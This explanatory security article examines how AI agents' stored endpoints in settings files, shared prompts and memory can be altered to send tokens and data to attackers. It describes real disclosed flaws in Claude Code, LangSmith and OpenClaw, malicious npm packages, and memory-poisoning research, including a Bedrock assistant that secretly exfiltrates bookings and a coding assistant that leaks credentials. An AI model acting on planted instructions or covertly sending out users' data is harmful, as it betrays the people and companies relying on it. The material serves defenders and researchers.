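# How AI agents send payment data, customer records and tokens to the wrong address when their stored settings are altered

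## What a stored endpoint is and how an agent uses it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read data, call tools and act over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and issue refunds, and much of that work involves sending data to other computers, such as those of a payment processor, a customer database or the firm that hosts the language model. The agent needs an address for each one. Usually somebody has saved those addresses in a settings file or a similar place, and the agent's software looks them up whenever it sends something. If an attacker changes a saved address, the agent carries on with its job but sends the data to a computer the attacker runs.

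### Model, harness, tool, endpoint

The language model takes in text and produces text. It has no network connection and cannot move money. The agent does everything else through its harness, the ordinary software around the model, which holds settings and credentials such as passwords and keys, and carries out actions. The harness gives the model descriptions of tools, which are pieces of code that each have a name and inputs to fill in, such as an order number and an amount. When the model's output contains a call to a tool, the harness runs the code and adds the result to the model's next input.

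An endpoint is the network address where a program sends requests to a service. Many programs store only the first part of the address, called the base URL, which identifies the server. The code then adds a fixed path for each operation. For example, one setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, selects the server, while the path for messages stays the same. Because all of a program's calls to a service use the same base URL, changing that one setting redirects all of them.

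A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent finds the order, checks the complaint against the returns policy and calls a refund tool. The harness then sends the retailer's payment processor the order details and an authentication token, a secret string that proves the request comes from the retailer. The processor's address is stored in a settings file that the retailer's engineers wrote months ago and have had no reason to open since. An attacker replaces that address with the address of another server.

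### Places that hold the address

The refund agent keeps its address in a file, but there are several other possibilities, and a single agent may use most of them.

- An environment variable is a named value that the operating system hands to a program when it starts. Claude Code can take both its base URL and its token from such variables.
- A settings file may cover one user, one project or a whole company. A project's file can travel with the code, and Anthropic warns developers against putting a credential in the shared one, because everyone who copies the project receives it.
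- An MCP server entry tells the harness how to reach a tool provider through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. For a remote provider the entry holds a network address. For a provider that runs on the same machine it holds a start command, and that provider may have stored endpoints of its own.
- A shared prompt is a set of standing instructions that the harness puts in front of the model in every session. It may include a line about where to send refunds.
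- A memory note is something the agent saved in an earlier session and reads again in later ones.

When several places hold a value for the same setting, precedence rules decide which one the program uses. In Claude Code, a value in a settings file overrides one that the developer typed into the terminal, according to Anthropic's documentation. The desktop version uses neither and takes the address from its own configuration. An administrator can also push one address to every developer's machine, and Anthropic says a developer's terminal setting cannot override it. An engineer who finds the right address in the terminal may therefore have checked a value that the program ignores. Claude Code's status command shows the base URL in use and the source of the credential, so it is a better check than reading any one file.

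The address is often stored next to a credential. Anthropic's sample settings block puts the two on adjacent lines, and database connection strings put them on one line. *The New .env*, a study by the security vendor Radware, found such strings, including passwords, in the instruction files that developers write for agents. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reported that documentation for MCP servers often recommends keeping credentials in configuration files. TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025* links this practice to more than 24,000 exposed secrets.

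Sometimes the agent's software stores secrets itself. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the whole command in a settings file, including any secrets in it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and found copies of that file in 103,617 projects. About one in fifty of those projects (1,994) exposed a secret. Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files and deployment notes. All three companies counted credentials that outsiders could read, not altered addresses, so their figures don't show how often the attack on the refund agent happens. They do show how much sensitive material is stored in files that few people look at.

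### One request, taken apart

The agent sends the refund as an HTTP request, the same format web browsers use. The request has an address, headers (short labelled lines, one of which carries the token) and a body.

| Part | In the refund request | Where the harness gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The processor's server, plus the path for refunds | Server from the stored endpoint, path from the tool's code |
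| Header | The retailer's authentication token | An environment variable, a settings file or a password vault |
| Body | Order number, customer's name, amount | The model's tool call and the order database |

The harness reads the stored endpoint first, when it starts and before the model has produced anything. Maher's *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* describes research by the monitoring company Datadog on two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which found that once a user has marked a project as trusted, its settings can run code before the user types a word. Claude Code also had a flaw that let a project's settings send its requests, including the key, to a server chosen by the project's author.

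When the complaint about the lamp arrives, the model reads it and produces a tool call with an order number and an amount. The call contains no address because the tool has no field for one, and the model has probably never received the address. The harness takes the call, adds the refund path to the base URL it read at the start, and attaches the token.

Tokens usually go in the "Authorization" header, so a single request delivers the whole token. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to send the token there in every HTTP request and forbids them to put it in the address. Claude Code uses that header or another one, depending on which variable holds the credential. If a helper program supplies the credential, Claude Code sends it in both.

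Next the harness's networking code turns the server's name into a numeric address, opens an encrypted connection and checks that the server's certificate matches the name in the stored endpoint. This check protects against some attackers. But if an attacker has changed the stored name to their own server's, the check can still pass, because that server can hold a valid certificate for its own name. The order details are then encrypted in transit, and the attacker's server decrypts them.

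According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a server's only part in the scheme is to check whether the token in the Authorization header is valid. This lets an honest server reject unknown callers, but it doesn't protect an agent that has connected to the wrong server. If an attacker runs that server and the retailer's token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, the attacker can keep it and use it.

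The attacker's server can also pass the request on to the real processor, so a successful reply suggests that the address works but is very weak evidence of who owns it. Many companies legitimately relay requests through a gateway, a server that stands between their agents and an AI provider, and Anthropic's gateway documentation lists what such a server should forward byte for byte. An attacker who relays requests in the same way could let the refund succeed. The customer would get the money, the agent would record a completed task, and the retailer would have no error to investigate.

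If the address sits in a shared prompt or a memory note, the model reads it. Suppose the retailer had given its agent a general tool for sending web requests, with a blank for the destination. The model would copy the address from its instructions into the tool call, and the harness would send the request there, even if an attacker had planted the address in the agent's memory. Because the model reads the address, it has at least some chance of flagging a bad one. In the ordinary refund tool, the address never reaches the model, so training the model better would not help.

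### What counts as a redirected request

In a redirected request, the task is legitimate, the contents are normal, and the stored destination is false. The refund for the broken lamp is an example. The customer is owed the refund, and the order details and token are what the processor receives every day, but the address in the settings file is wrong.

A stored address is false here if someone without the authority to change it has made it lead to an attacker's server. An unfamiliar address may be legitimate, such as one for a company's own gateway. An engineer's typing error can also send data to the wrong place, but nobody is waiting there to collect it. If an attacker tampers with the network's name lookup and leaves the settings alone, the stored address is still true, and inspecting the settings would not reveal the attack.

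Many attacks on agents don't meet the condition about the task. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model follows them. OECD's *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data* (2025) describes how researchers used this method to obtain private source code from GitLab Duo, an assistant for software developers. A hidden line in the lamp customer's email that made the refund agent upload the customer list would be the same kind of attack. Nobody at the retailer wanted an upload, and a log of the agent's actions would show one. Redirected refunds appear in the log as refunds, which the agent is supposed to issue.

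A single attack can include both a false task and redirected requests. An injected instruction might make an agent edit its own settings file, which is a false task, and every refund after that would be a redirected request. The definition therefore classifies individual requests rather than whole attacks.

A 2026 report from NordLayer, a network security company, describes the reverse failure, in which an agent sends the wrong data to the right address. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file. That file also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file in ten sessions over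 three weeks, and each time the contents went to the external AI service on which it ran. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Its output later included an admission of the leak and advice to replace the credentials.

Nobody had altered a stored address in that case. The assistant was working on a genuine task for the engineer and sent its requests to its usual AI service, but it put too much data in the request body. The account comes from one vendor, NordLayer, and describes one unnamed company using observations from NordLayer's own monitoring product, so it doesn't show how common such leaks are. It still matters for the refund agent, because a list of approved addresses would have let all ten transmissions through. If somebody had changed the AI service's stored address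 during those three weeks, the attacker would have received far more data than an ordinary request contains.

NordLayer's other incident fits neither pattern. An employee could not reach some internal pages through the company's official MCP connection, asked an assistant whether a separately created token would work, and learned that it did. The data and the server were both genuine, but the employee lacked permission.

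### The standard name for the nearest technique

Security teams rarely use the phrase "redirected request". The nearest entry in a standard catalogue is "Modify AI Agent Configuration" (AML.T0081) in *ATLAS* (2026), the list of techniques for attacking AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The entry, which dates from September 2025, describes attackers who change an agent's configuration files so that the change outlives any single agent and affects every agent that shares the files. PromptRiskDB, a public index that reproduces ATLAS entries, places it under persistence (keeping a foothold) and defence evasion.

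The AML.T0081 entry covers redirection in only half a sentence, which mentions sending outputs or tools to malicious services. The rest covers changing the system prompt, tampering with the knowledge sources an agent consults, adding hidden instructions that leak data, and switching off security controls such as the requirement that a human approve harmful actions. So a company that reports an AML.T0081 incident may not have lost any data.

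The entry is also too narrow in one respect, because it covers configuration files but a stored endpoint may be in a memory note, which ATLAS covers in a different entry under "AI Agent Context Poisoning". Another related entry covers tools whose code an attacker has altered. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the message as requested but silently blind-copies the attacker. The task is legitimate, and the stored settings may be correct because the false destination is in the tool's code.

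ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as having worked in research, "Demonstrated" as having worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" as having been used by an attacker in a real incident. The July 2026 edition rates AML.T0081 and memory poisoning "Demonstrated", and rates the altered tools and theft of data through an agent's tool calls "Realized". The grade for AML.T0081 covers the entire entry, so it doesn't show whether anyone has demonstrated the refund agent's specific case. The entry also lacks a ready set of defences. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of countermeasures, links attacks to defences through the files and other digital objects that both involve, but MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* lists no such objects yet.

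## Programs that send credentials to whatever address their settings name

LiteLLM is an open-source program that relays requests to AI providers. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024), it let callers choose the server that received their requests, and those requests included the operator's OpenAI key.

The LiteLLM caller had to supply the address every time. An address saved in a settings file, a shared prompt or a browser's storage is more useful to an attacker because it keeps working until somebody notices it. Since late 2024 researchers have found three products that accepted such an address from outsiders: Claude Code, LangSmith (a platform for building and testing AI applications) and OpenClaw (an AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer). In all three, as in the refund agent, ordinary program code read the address and attached the credential, and the model had no part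 in choosing the address.

### The settings file in a Claude Code project

Developers keep a project's code in a repository, a shared folder that records every change, and each developer works on a copy. Claude Code reads the project's settings file from that copy, and anyone allowed to change the code can also change that file.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point investigated how much such a file could control. In 2025 they had already found two ways for a project's settings to run commands on a developer's machine. They then noticed that the file could also set environment variables, including the base URL. At first they used this only to read Claude Code's traffic, by pointing it at a monitoring program on their own computer. Several requests arrived before they had responded to the trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts a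 folder. The requests contained file names from the project and recent notes on code changes, and every one carried the full API key.

If an attacker has written the address, events run in this order:

1. A developer copies the repository and starts Claude Code in its folder.
2. The harness reads the project's settings file and takes the base URL from it.
3. The harness sends its opening requests, with the developer's key, to that address.
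4. The trust prompt appears.
5. The developer accepts or declines, and the attacker has the key either way.

A careful developer would decline when a project looked suspicious, but declining came too late to help. An attacker could hide the setting in a useful code change, publish an attractive project and wait for people to copy it, or use one stolen employee account to alter a company's internal code. Donenfeld and Vanunu think all three methods are plausible because developers see settings files as background information and review them less strictly than program code.

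Check Point's researchers reported the flaw to Anthropic on 28 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it 61 days later, on 28 December, and published it as CVE-2026-21852 on 21 January 2026 (a CVE number identifies one flaw in a public catalogue). Check Point published its full account on 25 February. Fixes for the two command-running flaws the researchers had reported earlier took 36 and 19 days.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), a copy of the official record, lists 2.0.65 as the first safe version. Users with automatic updates already had that version when Anthropic disclosed the flaw. Starting with 2.0.65, Claude Code sends no requests to the model provider until the user accepts the trust prompt.

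The record contains two severity scores, 5.3 out of 10 (medium) from Anthropic's advisory and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. They come from different versions of the scoring system, and they also differ on the loss of confidentiality, which is rated low in the advisory and high in the database. The higher rating seems closer to what Donenfeld and Vanunu found, since the attacker received a complete, working key that could also open files shared by a whole team.

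### What the trust prompt covers

The fix changed the order of events but not the setting itself, so how much it helps depends on what a user agrees to by accepting the prompt. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) describes tests that the company's researchers ran between 8 and 27 July 2026 on six versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.152 to 2.1.220. They set up a server to stand in for the attacker's, gave Claude Code a fake but recognisable token, ran an ordinary command and checked whether the token reached the server. It did with every version they tested. To learn which credential Claude Code was sending, they ran it with and without the file that holds the user's sign-in token, changing nothing else. The server received the token only when the file was there.

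Those runs show that Claude Code sends its credential to a custom address, as it must if a company wants to use its own gateway. To test who can set the address, the researchers put it only in a project's committed settings file (part of the shared code) on version 2.1.220 and opened the project in a folder that counted as trusted. Three requests reached their server with the sign-in token attached. As a control, they moved the address into the environment and pointed it at a second server, which received the same kind of requests. The session was therefore working normally in both runs, and the file alone was enough to redirect it.

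Claude Code stores trust as a yes-or-no flag for a folder's path, regardless of the folder's contents, and it also trusts every folder below a trusted one. On the test machine the user's home folder had the flag, so every project below it opened without a prompt. Backslash's researchers reopened a trusted folder and saw no prompt, and they found no field that records what the settings contained when the user accepted. They concluded that an attacker could use an ordinary code change to add a new address to a project weeks after a developer had trusted it, and Claude Code would apply it silently. This follows from what they observed, although the write-up lists no separate test in which the file changed after the user had given trust.

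Claude Code also has a scripted mode, in which another program starts it with nobody at the keyboard, for example to check every proposed code change. This mode has no trust prompt. The researchers ran it in an isolated environment, in a folder that Claude Code had never opened, with the address only in the committed file, and Claude Code still sent the sign-in token to their server. They saw this first on version 2.1.7 and again on 2.1.220. Backslash considers this the more serious problem, which seems right, because the retailer's refund agent also runs with nobody watching and an on-screen prompt wouldn't protect it.

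Backslash found that setting an API key in scripted mode stopped the sign-in token from being sent, but two interactive runs did not reproduce this. The researchers could not explain why, and they warn readers not to rely on a key for protection. The difference may arise because, according to Anthropic's documentation, scripted mode always uses an API key if it finds one, whereas an interactive session needs the user's approval before the key replaces the sign-in. If so, the attacker would probably have received the API key instead of the token in scripted mode, but Backslash did not capture where the key went. It also did not measure how long either type of credential stays valid or try to use a captured sign-in token.

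### Anthropic's reply and the dispute over committed files

Anthropic rated Backslash's report "Informative", a label companies use for reports that they don't think describe a vulnerability needing a fix. The only account of Anthropic's reasoning comes from Backslash, and it covers an address set in the user's shell, the command window from which Claude Code starts. According to Backslash, Anthropic says that Claude Code is supposed to take settings from the environment it starts in, and that anyone who can set a variable in a user's shell already controls that user's machine. Backslash agrees that this isn't a vulnerability.

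Backslash doesn't accept the same argument for a committed file, because an attacker can use the file without access to the developer's machine and needs only a code change that somebody approves. It also objects that a user who agreed to a folder once did not agree to whatever later appeared in it. It raised this point with Anthropic separately and promised to publish the answer, but did not have one when the article appeared on 2 August 2026.

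Anthropic has a reasonable case here too, although Backslash doesn't attribute it to the company. A team that uses a gateway needs some way to give everyone its address, and the project's settings file is a convenient one. More importantly, a trusted project's settings can already run commands on the machine, as Donenfeld and Vanunu showed. Backslash also cites research in which the same kind of committed files ran code in four coding agents. An attacker who controls the file could therefore run a command that steals the token, even if the address were blocked.

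This argument from the user's consent has two weaknesses. A reviewer is more likely to question an unexplained command than a web address that resembles a company gateway. In scripted mode, nobody has agreed to trust anything, so the argument does not apply.

Anthropic also treats some committed settings as too risky even in a trusted folder. Claude Code can export telemetry (a record of its own activity), but it ignores project settings that choose the server for its detailed traces or add the user's prompts to the export. The documentation's entry for the base URL has no such restriction. In Backslash's tests, a repository's settings redirected the prompts themselves, along with the token, even though they are not allowed to choose where exported copies of the prompts go. The two rules are hard to reconcile. Backslash wants Claude Code to show a prompt naming the destination before it sends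 a credential, which would be a smaller change than ignoring the committed address altogether.

### Changes after the July tests

Anthropic has since tightened several related settings. In August 2026, it stopped a repository's settings from making Remote Control, a feature for steering a session from another device, connect automatically (Anthropic, 2026). The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.225* list a new trust prompt that appears when the "claude agents" command runs in an untrusted folder.

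Anthropic's change log for 30 October to 10 November 2026 has three relevant entries. Claude Code's telemetry now includes a field for a custom base URL, so companies that collect this data can search for custom addresses. The gateway software that Anthropic supplies to companies began to warn operators about base URL variables in its environment, and three days later it began to ignore those variables when connecting to three cloud providers. An operator who wants a different address must now set it in the gateway's own configuration. Anthropic gives no reason for the change. As a result of it, the gateway no longer does what the company defended as normal for a command-line tool. No entry from those twelve days mentions base URLs in committed files.

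Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists version 2.1.335 on 3 December 2026, 115 version numbers after the last one Backslash tested. Backslash's results are good evidence of how the program behaved in July but much weaker evidence of how it behaves now.

The order in which settings files override one another affects who can defend themselves in the meantime. According to Anthropic, a value in a project's shared file overrides the same value in the user's personal file, so a developer who has saved the right address for all projects would have it overridden in any project that sets another. Settings that an organisation deploys centrally override both, so a company that sets the base URL there should be safe from a different one committed to a project. An individual developer can put the right address in the project's personal local file, which also overrides the shared one,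 but has to do this for each project.

### Shared agents and prompts in LangSmith

Claude Code's settings file sits among the project's files, where a developer can open it. The company LangChain runs the LangSmith platform and a public hub where users publish agents and prompts for others to try. On LangSmith, the address came inside an agent or prompt that people had chosen for other reasons.

The Hacker News describes a flaw in LangSmith that Noma Security found and named AgentSmith. LangSmith let an agent's creator route the agent's model traffic through a proxy, a relay server of the creator's choice, so that people could test prompts on any compatible model. An attacker could publish an agent that used the attacker's own proxy. When a user pressed "Try It" on that agent and typed something, the whole conversation went through the attacker's server, along with the user's OpenAI key and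 any attached documents, images and voice recordings.

The user saw a working agent. If they copied it into their company's account, the proxy setting came with it, and the company's data would have kept passing through the attacker's server for as long as anyone used the agent. The attacker wrote the setting in their own agent, so nobody had tampered with a file in the usual sense. The address became the wrong one when somebody else used the agent with their own key and data.

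Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain had fixed it by 6 November. The fix also warns users when they copy an agent that contains a custom proxy. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8.

A similar problem turned up later in LangSmith's software development kit (SDK), the code library through which a company's own applications use the platform. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) contains the advisory, and Corgea's *LangSmith SDK* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-45134. An application can fetch a prompt from the hub each time it needs one. Besides the wording, the prompt may contain settings for the model, including a base URL and extra headers. The SDK built its connection from those settings whether the prompt belonged to the company or to a stranger.

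An application was exposed if it fetched a public prompt that an untrusted or compromised account had published or changed, and nobody had checked the contents. The redirected requests could include the system prompt, documents the application had looked up, and the credentials for the AI provider. Someone who read only the prompt's wording would have found nothing wrong. The advisory recommends that developers treat prompts as executable configuration and review them as they would program code.

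Version 0.8.0 of the Python library and version 0.6.0 of the JavaScript one refuse public prompts unless the developer sets an option whose name begins with "dangerously". The advisory recommends setting it only after reviewing the prompt itself, because trusting the publisher isn't enough. But the option stays in the application's code, so it could admit a later version of the same prompt that an attacker has altered. Backslash found a similar timing problem with folder trust.

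The new check doesn't cover prompts from the company's own account. An attacker with a leaked LangSmith key or a colleague's login can replace one of those prompts, and the company's applications will fetch it without a warning. LangChain considers this the customer's responsibility, which is fair in that no library can distinguish a colleague from a thief who has the colleague's password. One stolen LangSmith key could also expose AI provider keys, because each redirected application may send its provider's key to the attacker.

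### A link that changed OpenClaw's gateway

Attackers could exploit the OpenClaw flaw without a file, agent or prompt. OpenClaw connects to messaging services and can read files and run commands. Its user controls it from a browser page that connects to its gateway, the program that carries out the agent's actions. The browser stores the token that the gateway requires.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) records that OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 took the gateway's address from the web link that opened the page, then connected and sent the token without asking the user. SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* traces this to one function, which saved the address from the link without checking it. An attacker only had to get a signed-in user to click a prepared link. The page then replaced its stored gateway address with the attacker's and sent the token, along with the device's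 identifier and public key, in its opening message. The attacker could then use the token on the real gateway to take control of the agent.

Many users run the gateway so that it accepts connections only from their own computer, but this doesn't protect them from the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that the victim's browser is already on that computer and opens the connection outwards to the attacker. GitLab scores the flaw at 8.8.

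Version 2026.1.29 shows a confirmation prompt whenever the gateway address changes. Later versions also reject incoming connections from websites that the user hasn't allowed.

### Who could write the address and what the user saw

| Case | Who could write the address | What the user saw before the credential left | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code before 2.0.65 | Anyone who could get a settings file into a repository | No prompt | Holds requests until the user accepts the trust prompt |
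| Claude Code 2.1.220, trusted folder | Anyone who could get a settings file into a repository, including after the user gave trust | No new prompt | No fix known; Anthropic rated the report "Informative" |
| Claude Code 2.1.220, scripted mode | Anyone who could get a settings file into a repository | No prompt, because the mode has none | No fix known; Anthropic rated the report "Informative" |
| LangSmith, AgentSmith | Anyone who could publish an agent on the hub | A working agent | Warns users who copy an agent with a custom proxy |
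| LangSmith SDK | The publisher of a public prompt, or whoever had taken over the account | An ordinary prompt, with no warning | Refuses public prompts unless the developer opts in |
| OpenClaw before 2026.1.29 | Anyone whose link the user clicked on | No prompt | Asks for confirmation when the address changes |

OpenClaw was the easiest to attack, since the attacker needed one click and no account. A committed settings file usually has to get past at least one reviewer, unless the victim copies the attacker's own project. LangSmith was in between, because anyone could publish there but a user had to choose the attacker's agent or prompt from many others.

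In every row the user received no information about the destination. OpenClaw's fix deals with this most directly, because its prompt depends on the address. Claude Code's prompt depends on the folder, and a user who answers it may not know that an address is involved. The AgentSmith warning appears when the user makes a copy, which is a good time to decide, but it relies on the user knowing what a custom proxy could do.

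### Malicious packages that write agent settings

All of these findings come from researchers who tested the products themselves. There is also evidence of use by attackers, most of it from npm, the public registry where developers get JavaScript packages.

The clearest example is a package called "anthropic-setup", which Amazon's security scanner analysed in OSV's *MAL-2026-12510* (first published on 5 August 2026). Its stated purpose was to help people set up access to Anthropic's service, and it asked them for their API key. It then saved the key in Claude Code's personal settings file, along with the base URL of an unrelated server. After that, the genuine Claude Code program sent every prompt to that server with the key attached.

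The user had already given the package the key, so its author could have stolen the key without changing any address. Changing the address also gave the author a continuing copy of the user's work. The change would remain even if the user deleted the package, because it was in Claude Code's personal settings file, which applies to every project on the machine. The record does not include the number of downloads or victims.

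*FauxCode*, by the security vendor Xygeni, describes an earlier package, "heibai", which appeared on npm on 1 April 2026 as a modified copy of Claude Code. It wrote another server's address into the personal settings file and into a variable set in the user's shell configuration files. Other tools that read the variable would also have used that address, and reinstalling Claude Code would not have removed it. The package also asked for a phone number and password and sent them to a website with "claude" in its name. Xygeni treats this as phishing, but the write-up doesn't rule out an unofficial reseller of access to Claude, which would also need its customers to log in and use its server. In either case the operator would have received the users' prompts and keys.

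Xygeni groups "heibai" with a second set of packages from a different publisher, and the evidence against those packages is weaker. They contain code that can relay Claude Code's traffic through another server, but by Xygeni's account the code uses Anthropic's address unless somebody supplies a different one. Xygeni does not identify any attacker's address that the publisher had filled in.

A package can also take over an agent's traffic without a false address. OSV's *MAL-2026-4522* describes an installer that put its author's API keys into the user's agent settings, so that prompts went to the real providers' servers but through AI accounts that the author owned. Checking the addresses would not have revealed the problem.

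In *Sneaky NPM packages targeting Claude Code* (October 2025), McCarty reported a fake version of Claude Code in which the attacker had altered the program instead of its settings. It contained the genuine program plus three extra files, which intercepted conversations and credentials and sent copies to the attacker. According to MyBroadband, the package had 207 downloads at the time of the report and 435 by the time npm removed it. Those figures are an upper limit on the number of victims, and probably a generous one, because security scanners and automatic mirrors also download packages.

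Attackers have also edited agent settings for other purposes. AI Productivity, a less authoritative source, reports that 32 compromised npm packages wrote themselves into Claude Code's start-up settings so that their code would run each time the program opened. The code then collected credentials, but the AI provider's address was unchanged.

VPN Central's *Claude Code MCP Traffic Can Be Hijacked to Steal OAuth Tokens* reports a demonstration that resembles a redirected request more closely than several of these criminal cases do. Researchers showed that a malicious package could change the MCP server addresses in the file where Claude Code stores them, and so capture the tokens that the agent uses for other online services. They also showed how a command that runs at the start of each session could restore the false address after the user had corrected it. VPN Central presents the exercise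 as a warning.

None of these records identifies a person or company that lost a token, a customer record or money because somebody changed an agent's stored address. When Anthropic published CVE-2026-21852, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of it. The GCVE page also shows an automated estimate, dated 2 October 2026, of about a 28% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw, which is high for such estimates. Tenable's *CVE-2024-6587* cites a report on a surge in attacks on flaws of the same general type as LiteLLM's, but it mentions no stolen key.

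There is good evidence that people have published packages designed to redirect agents, but no evidence yet of a particular theft. The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there are none, because victims may not notice. In Backslash's tests the redirected session looked normal on screen, and a victim whose requests were relayed, like the retailer in the refund example, would see no error.

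## Models that treat a planted address as their own knowledge

In every case so far, program code chose the address, but when an agent keeps the address in long-term memory, the model supplies it. To change that address, an attacker may only need the agent to read a false statement and save it, and doesn't have to get a file past a reviewer or a package onto somebody's machine.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent has long-term memory and a general tool for sending web requests. An email that appears to come from the payment processor gives a new address for refunds. The agent reads it while dealing with the broken lamp and saves the new address as a useful fact. A week later, another customer returns a kettle, and the agent finds its note and sends the refund request to that address. By then the email is no longer in the model's input, and the note looks like everything else the agent has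 learned about its job.

### How a false statement loses its source

A model receives a session's standing instructions, user messages, web pages, emails and saved notes as one continuous text. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), this is why the model can't reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a statement came from.

Saving the statement makes this worse because memory software often shortens or rewrites what it stores. For example, "an email from an unfamiliar sender gave a new refund address" can become "refunds go to this address". Dash and colleagues found that agents typically have no check between deciding to save something and saving it, and no robust record of where an entry came from. In the next session, the harness gives the model the note as prior knowledge.

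*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a software address. An attacker publishes a documentation page that falsely names the attacker's server as the official mirror (an approved source of copies) for a software package. An agent reads the page and saves the claim as an installation note. When a user later asks for help installing the package, the agent recommends the attacker's server. The paper uses this example to explain the attack and doesn't report it as a test result.

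The attack works only if the agent saves the statement, retrieves it for a relevant task, and acts on it. The attacker can't see any of these steps. In the experiments below, the attacker controlled only some text that the agent would read, and could not read or edit the memory, pose as the user or take part in the later session. But one successful save can affect many sessions, whereas an ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the model's input.

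### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways in which agents write to long-term memory, according to what starts the save and what determines its content.

The simplest way to plant an entry in an agent's memory is to tell the agent to remember it. Agents store what users ask them to remember, and because the model can't reliably tell a user's request from similar wording in a document, a web page containing such a request may have the same effect. In some attacks, the hostile text tells the agent to save an entry once the user agrees to something, so a "yes" to an unrelated question triggers the save.

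Many agents also have a standing save policy, an instruction from the developer to keep whatever seems relevant or important. OpenClaw, the assistant whose gateway address attackers could change with a link, uses similarly vague criteria. An attacker can exploit such a policy without giving a command, by supplying a statement that seems worth keeping. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a network administration document describes re-entering login details at an outside address as standard procedure for staying on the WiFi, and the agent saves this as network policy. The refund agent would pick up the false address in the same way, since a good assistant should remember that a supplier has moved and the false email can be worded just like a genuine one.

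In compaction, the harness prompts the model to summarise its context (the text it can take in at once) when the context fills up or a session ends, and keeps the result. Compaction prompts usually don't tell the model to treat outside material differently from the user's own words. A claim that appears several times in a document can seem important and end up in the summary. Long documents also fill the context faster, so an attacker has some influence over when compaction happens and what is in the context then.

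The last route is through skills that agents write for themselves. After finishing a task, some agents save the steps as a reusable skill, especially if the workflow was new or the agent had to recover from an error. Dash and colleagues describe a file that explains how a data project was set up, including a step that downloads the configuration from an attacker's address. The agent follows the account, finishes the job and saves all the steps, including the false one. Each later run without an error then counts as confirmation, and later revisions of the skill build on the false step. The refund agent would be especially exposed if the attacker passed each refund on to the real processor, because every refund would succeed.

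### A poisoned summary on Amazon Bedrock

In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the compaction route on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building agents. The team built a travel assistant that could read websites and book, look up and cancel trips, with a separate memory for each user. At the end of a session, Bedrock has a model summarise the conversation, stores the summary for up to 365 days, and adds it to the agent's standing instructions in that user's later sessions.

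The attack began with a web page that contained instructions invisible to a human reader. The attacker had to persuade the user to give the page's address to the assistant. The assistant read the page and answered normally, because the hidden text targeted only the summarising step. When the session ended, the page's contents went into the summarising prompt along with the rest of the conversation. The hidden text imitated that prompt's structure, so the model mistook part of the page for instructions and copied the attacker's goals into the summary under an invented topic. Bedrock stored the summary automatically.

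Several days later the user came back and booked another trip. The assistant made the booking and, out of the user's sight, also sent the booking details to the attacker's server by putting them in a web address it requested with its web-reading tool.

In the first section's terms, this was a false task and not a redirected request, because the booking went to the right system and the planted entry caused an additional web request. A false refund address in memory would not cause an extra request that someone could notice.

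Unit 42 ran the assistant on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default prompts and left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for hostile text, switched off. Amazon told Unit 42 that turning on the filter's protection against prompt attacks would be effective. Unit 42 accepts that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this attack, and doesn't consider it a flaw in Bedrock. The article doesn't report a success rate or any run with the protections on. It is good evidence that stored text can make an agent send out data days after the agent read the text, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

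### Write rates and recall rates in MPBench

Dash and colleagues measured how often such attacks work with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 hostile test cases covering work such as email, calendars, files and web browsing. In each case, the agent gets an ordinary task and some outside material containing a planted statement. After the session, a second model checks whether the agent's memory contains the statement or a paraphrase, which gives the write rate. A new session then begins with a related question, and the second model checks whether the agent's response reflects the planted statement. The recall rate is the share of saved statements that pass this second check.

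They tested OpenClaw and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research that can write its own skills. Both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with their default memory settings. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of planted statements that got all the way through:

| What the attacker planted | Route into memory | HERMES: write × recall | OpenClaw: write × recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command to save something | Direct instruction | 42.67% × 86.33% = 36.8% | 18.25% × 44.23% = 8.1% |
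| A command that waits for the user to agree | Direct instruction | 76.00% × 92.76% = 70.5% | 67.89% × 13.79% = 9.4% |
| A claim repeated several times | Compaction | 85.17% × 69.86% = 59.5% | 45.10% × 11.31% = 5.1% |
| A plausible false fact | Standing save policy | 64.50% × 42.12% = 27.2% | 8.33% × 5.93% = 0.5% |
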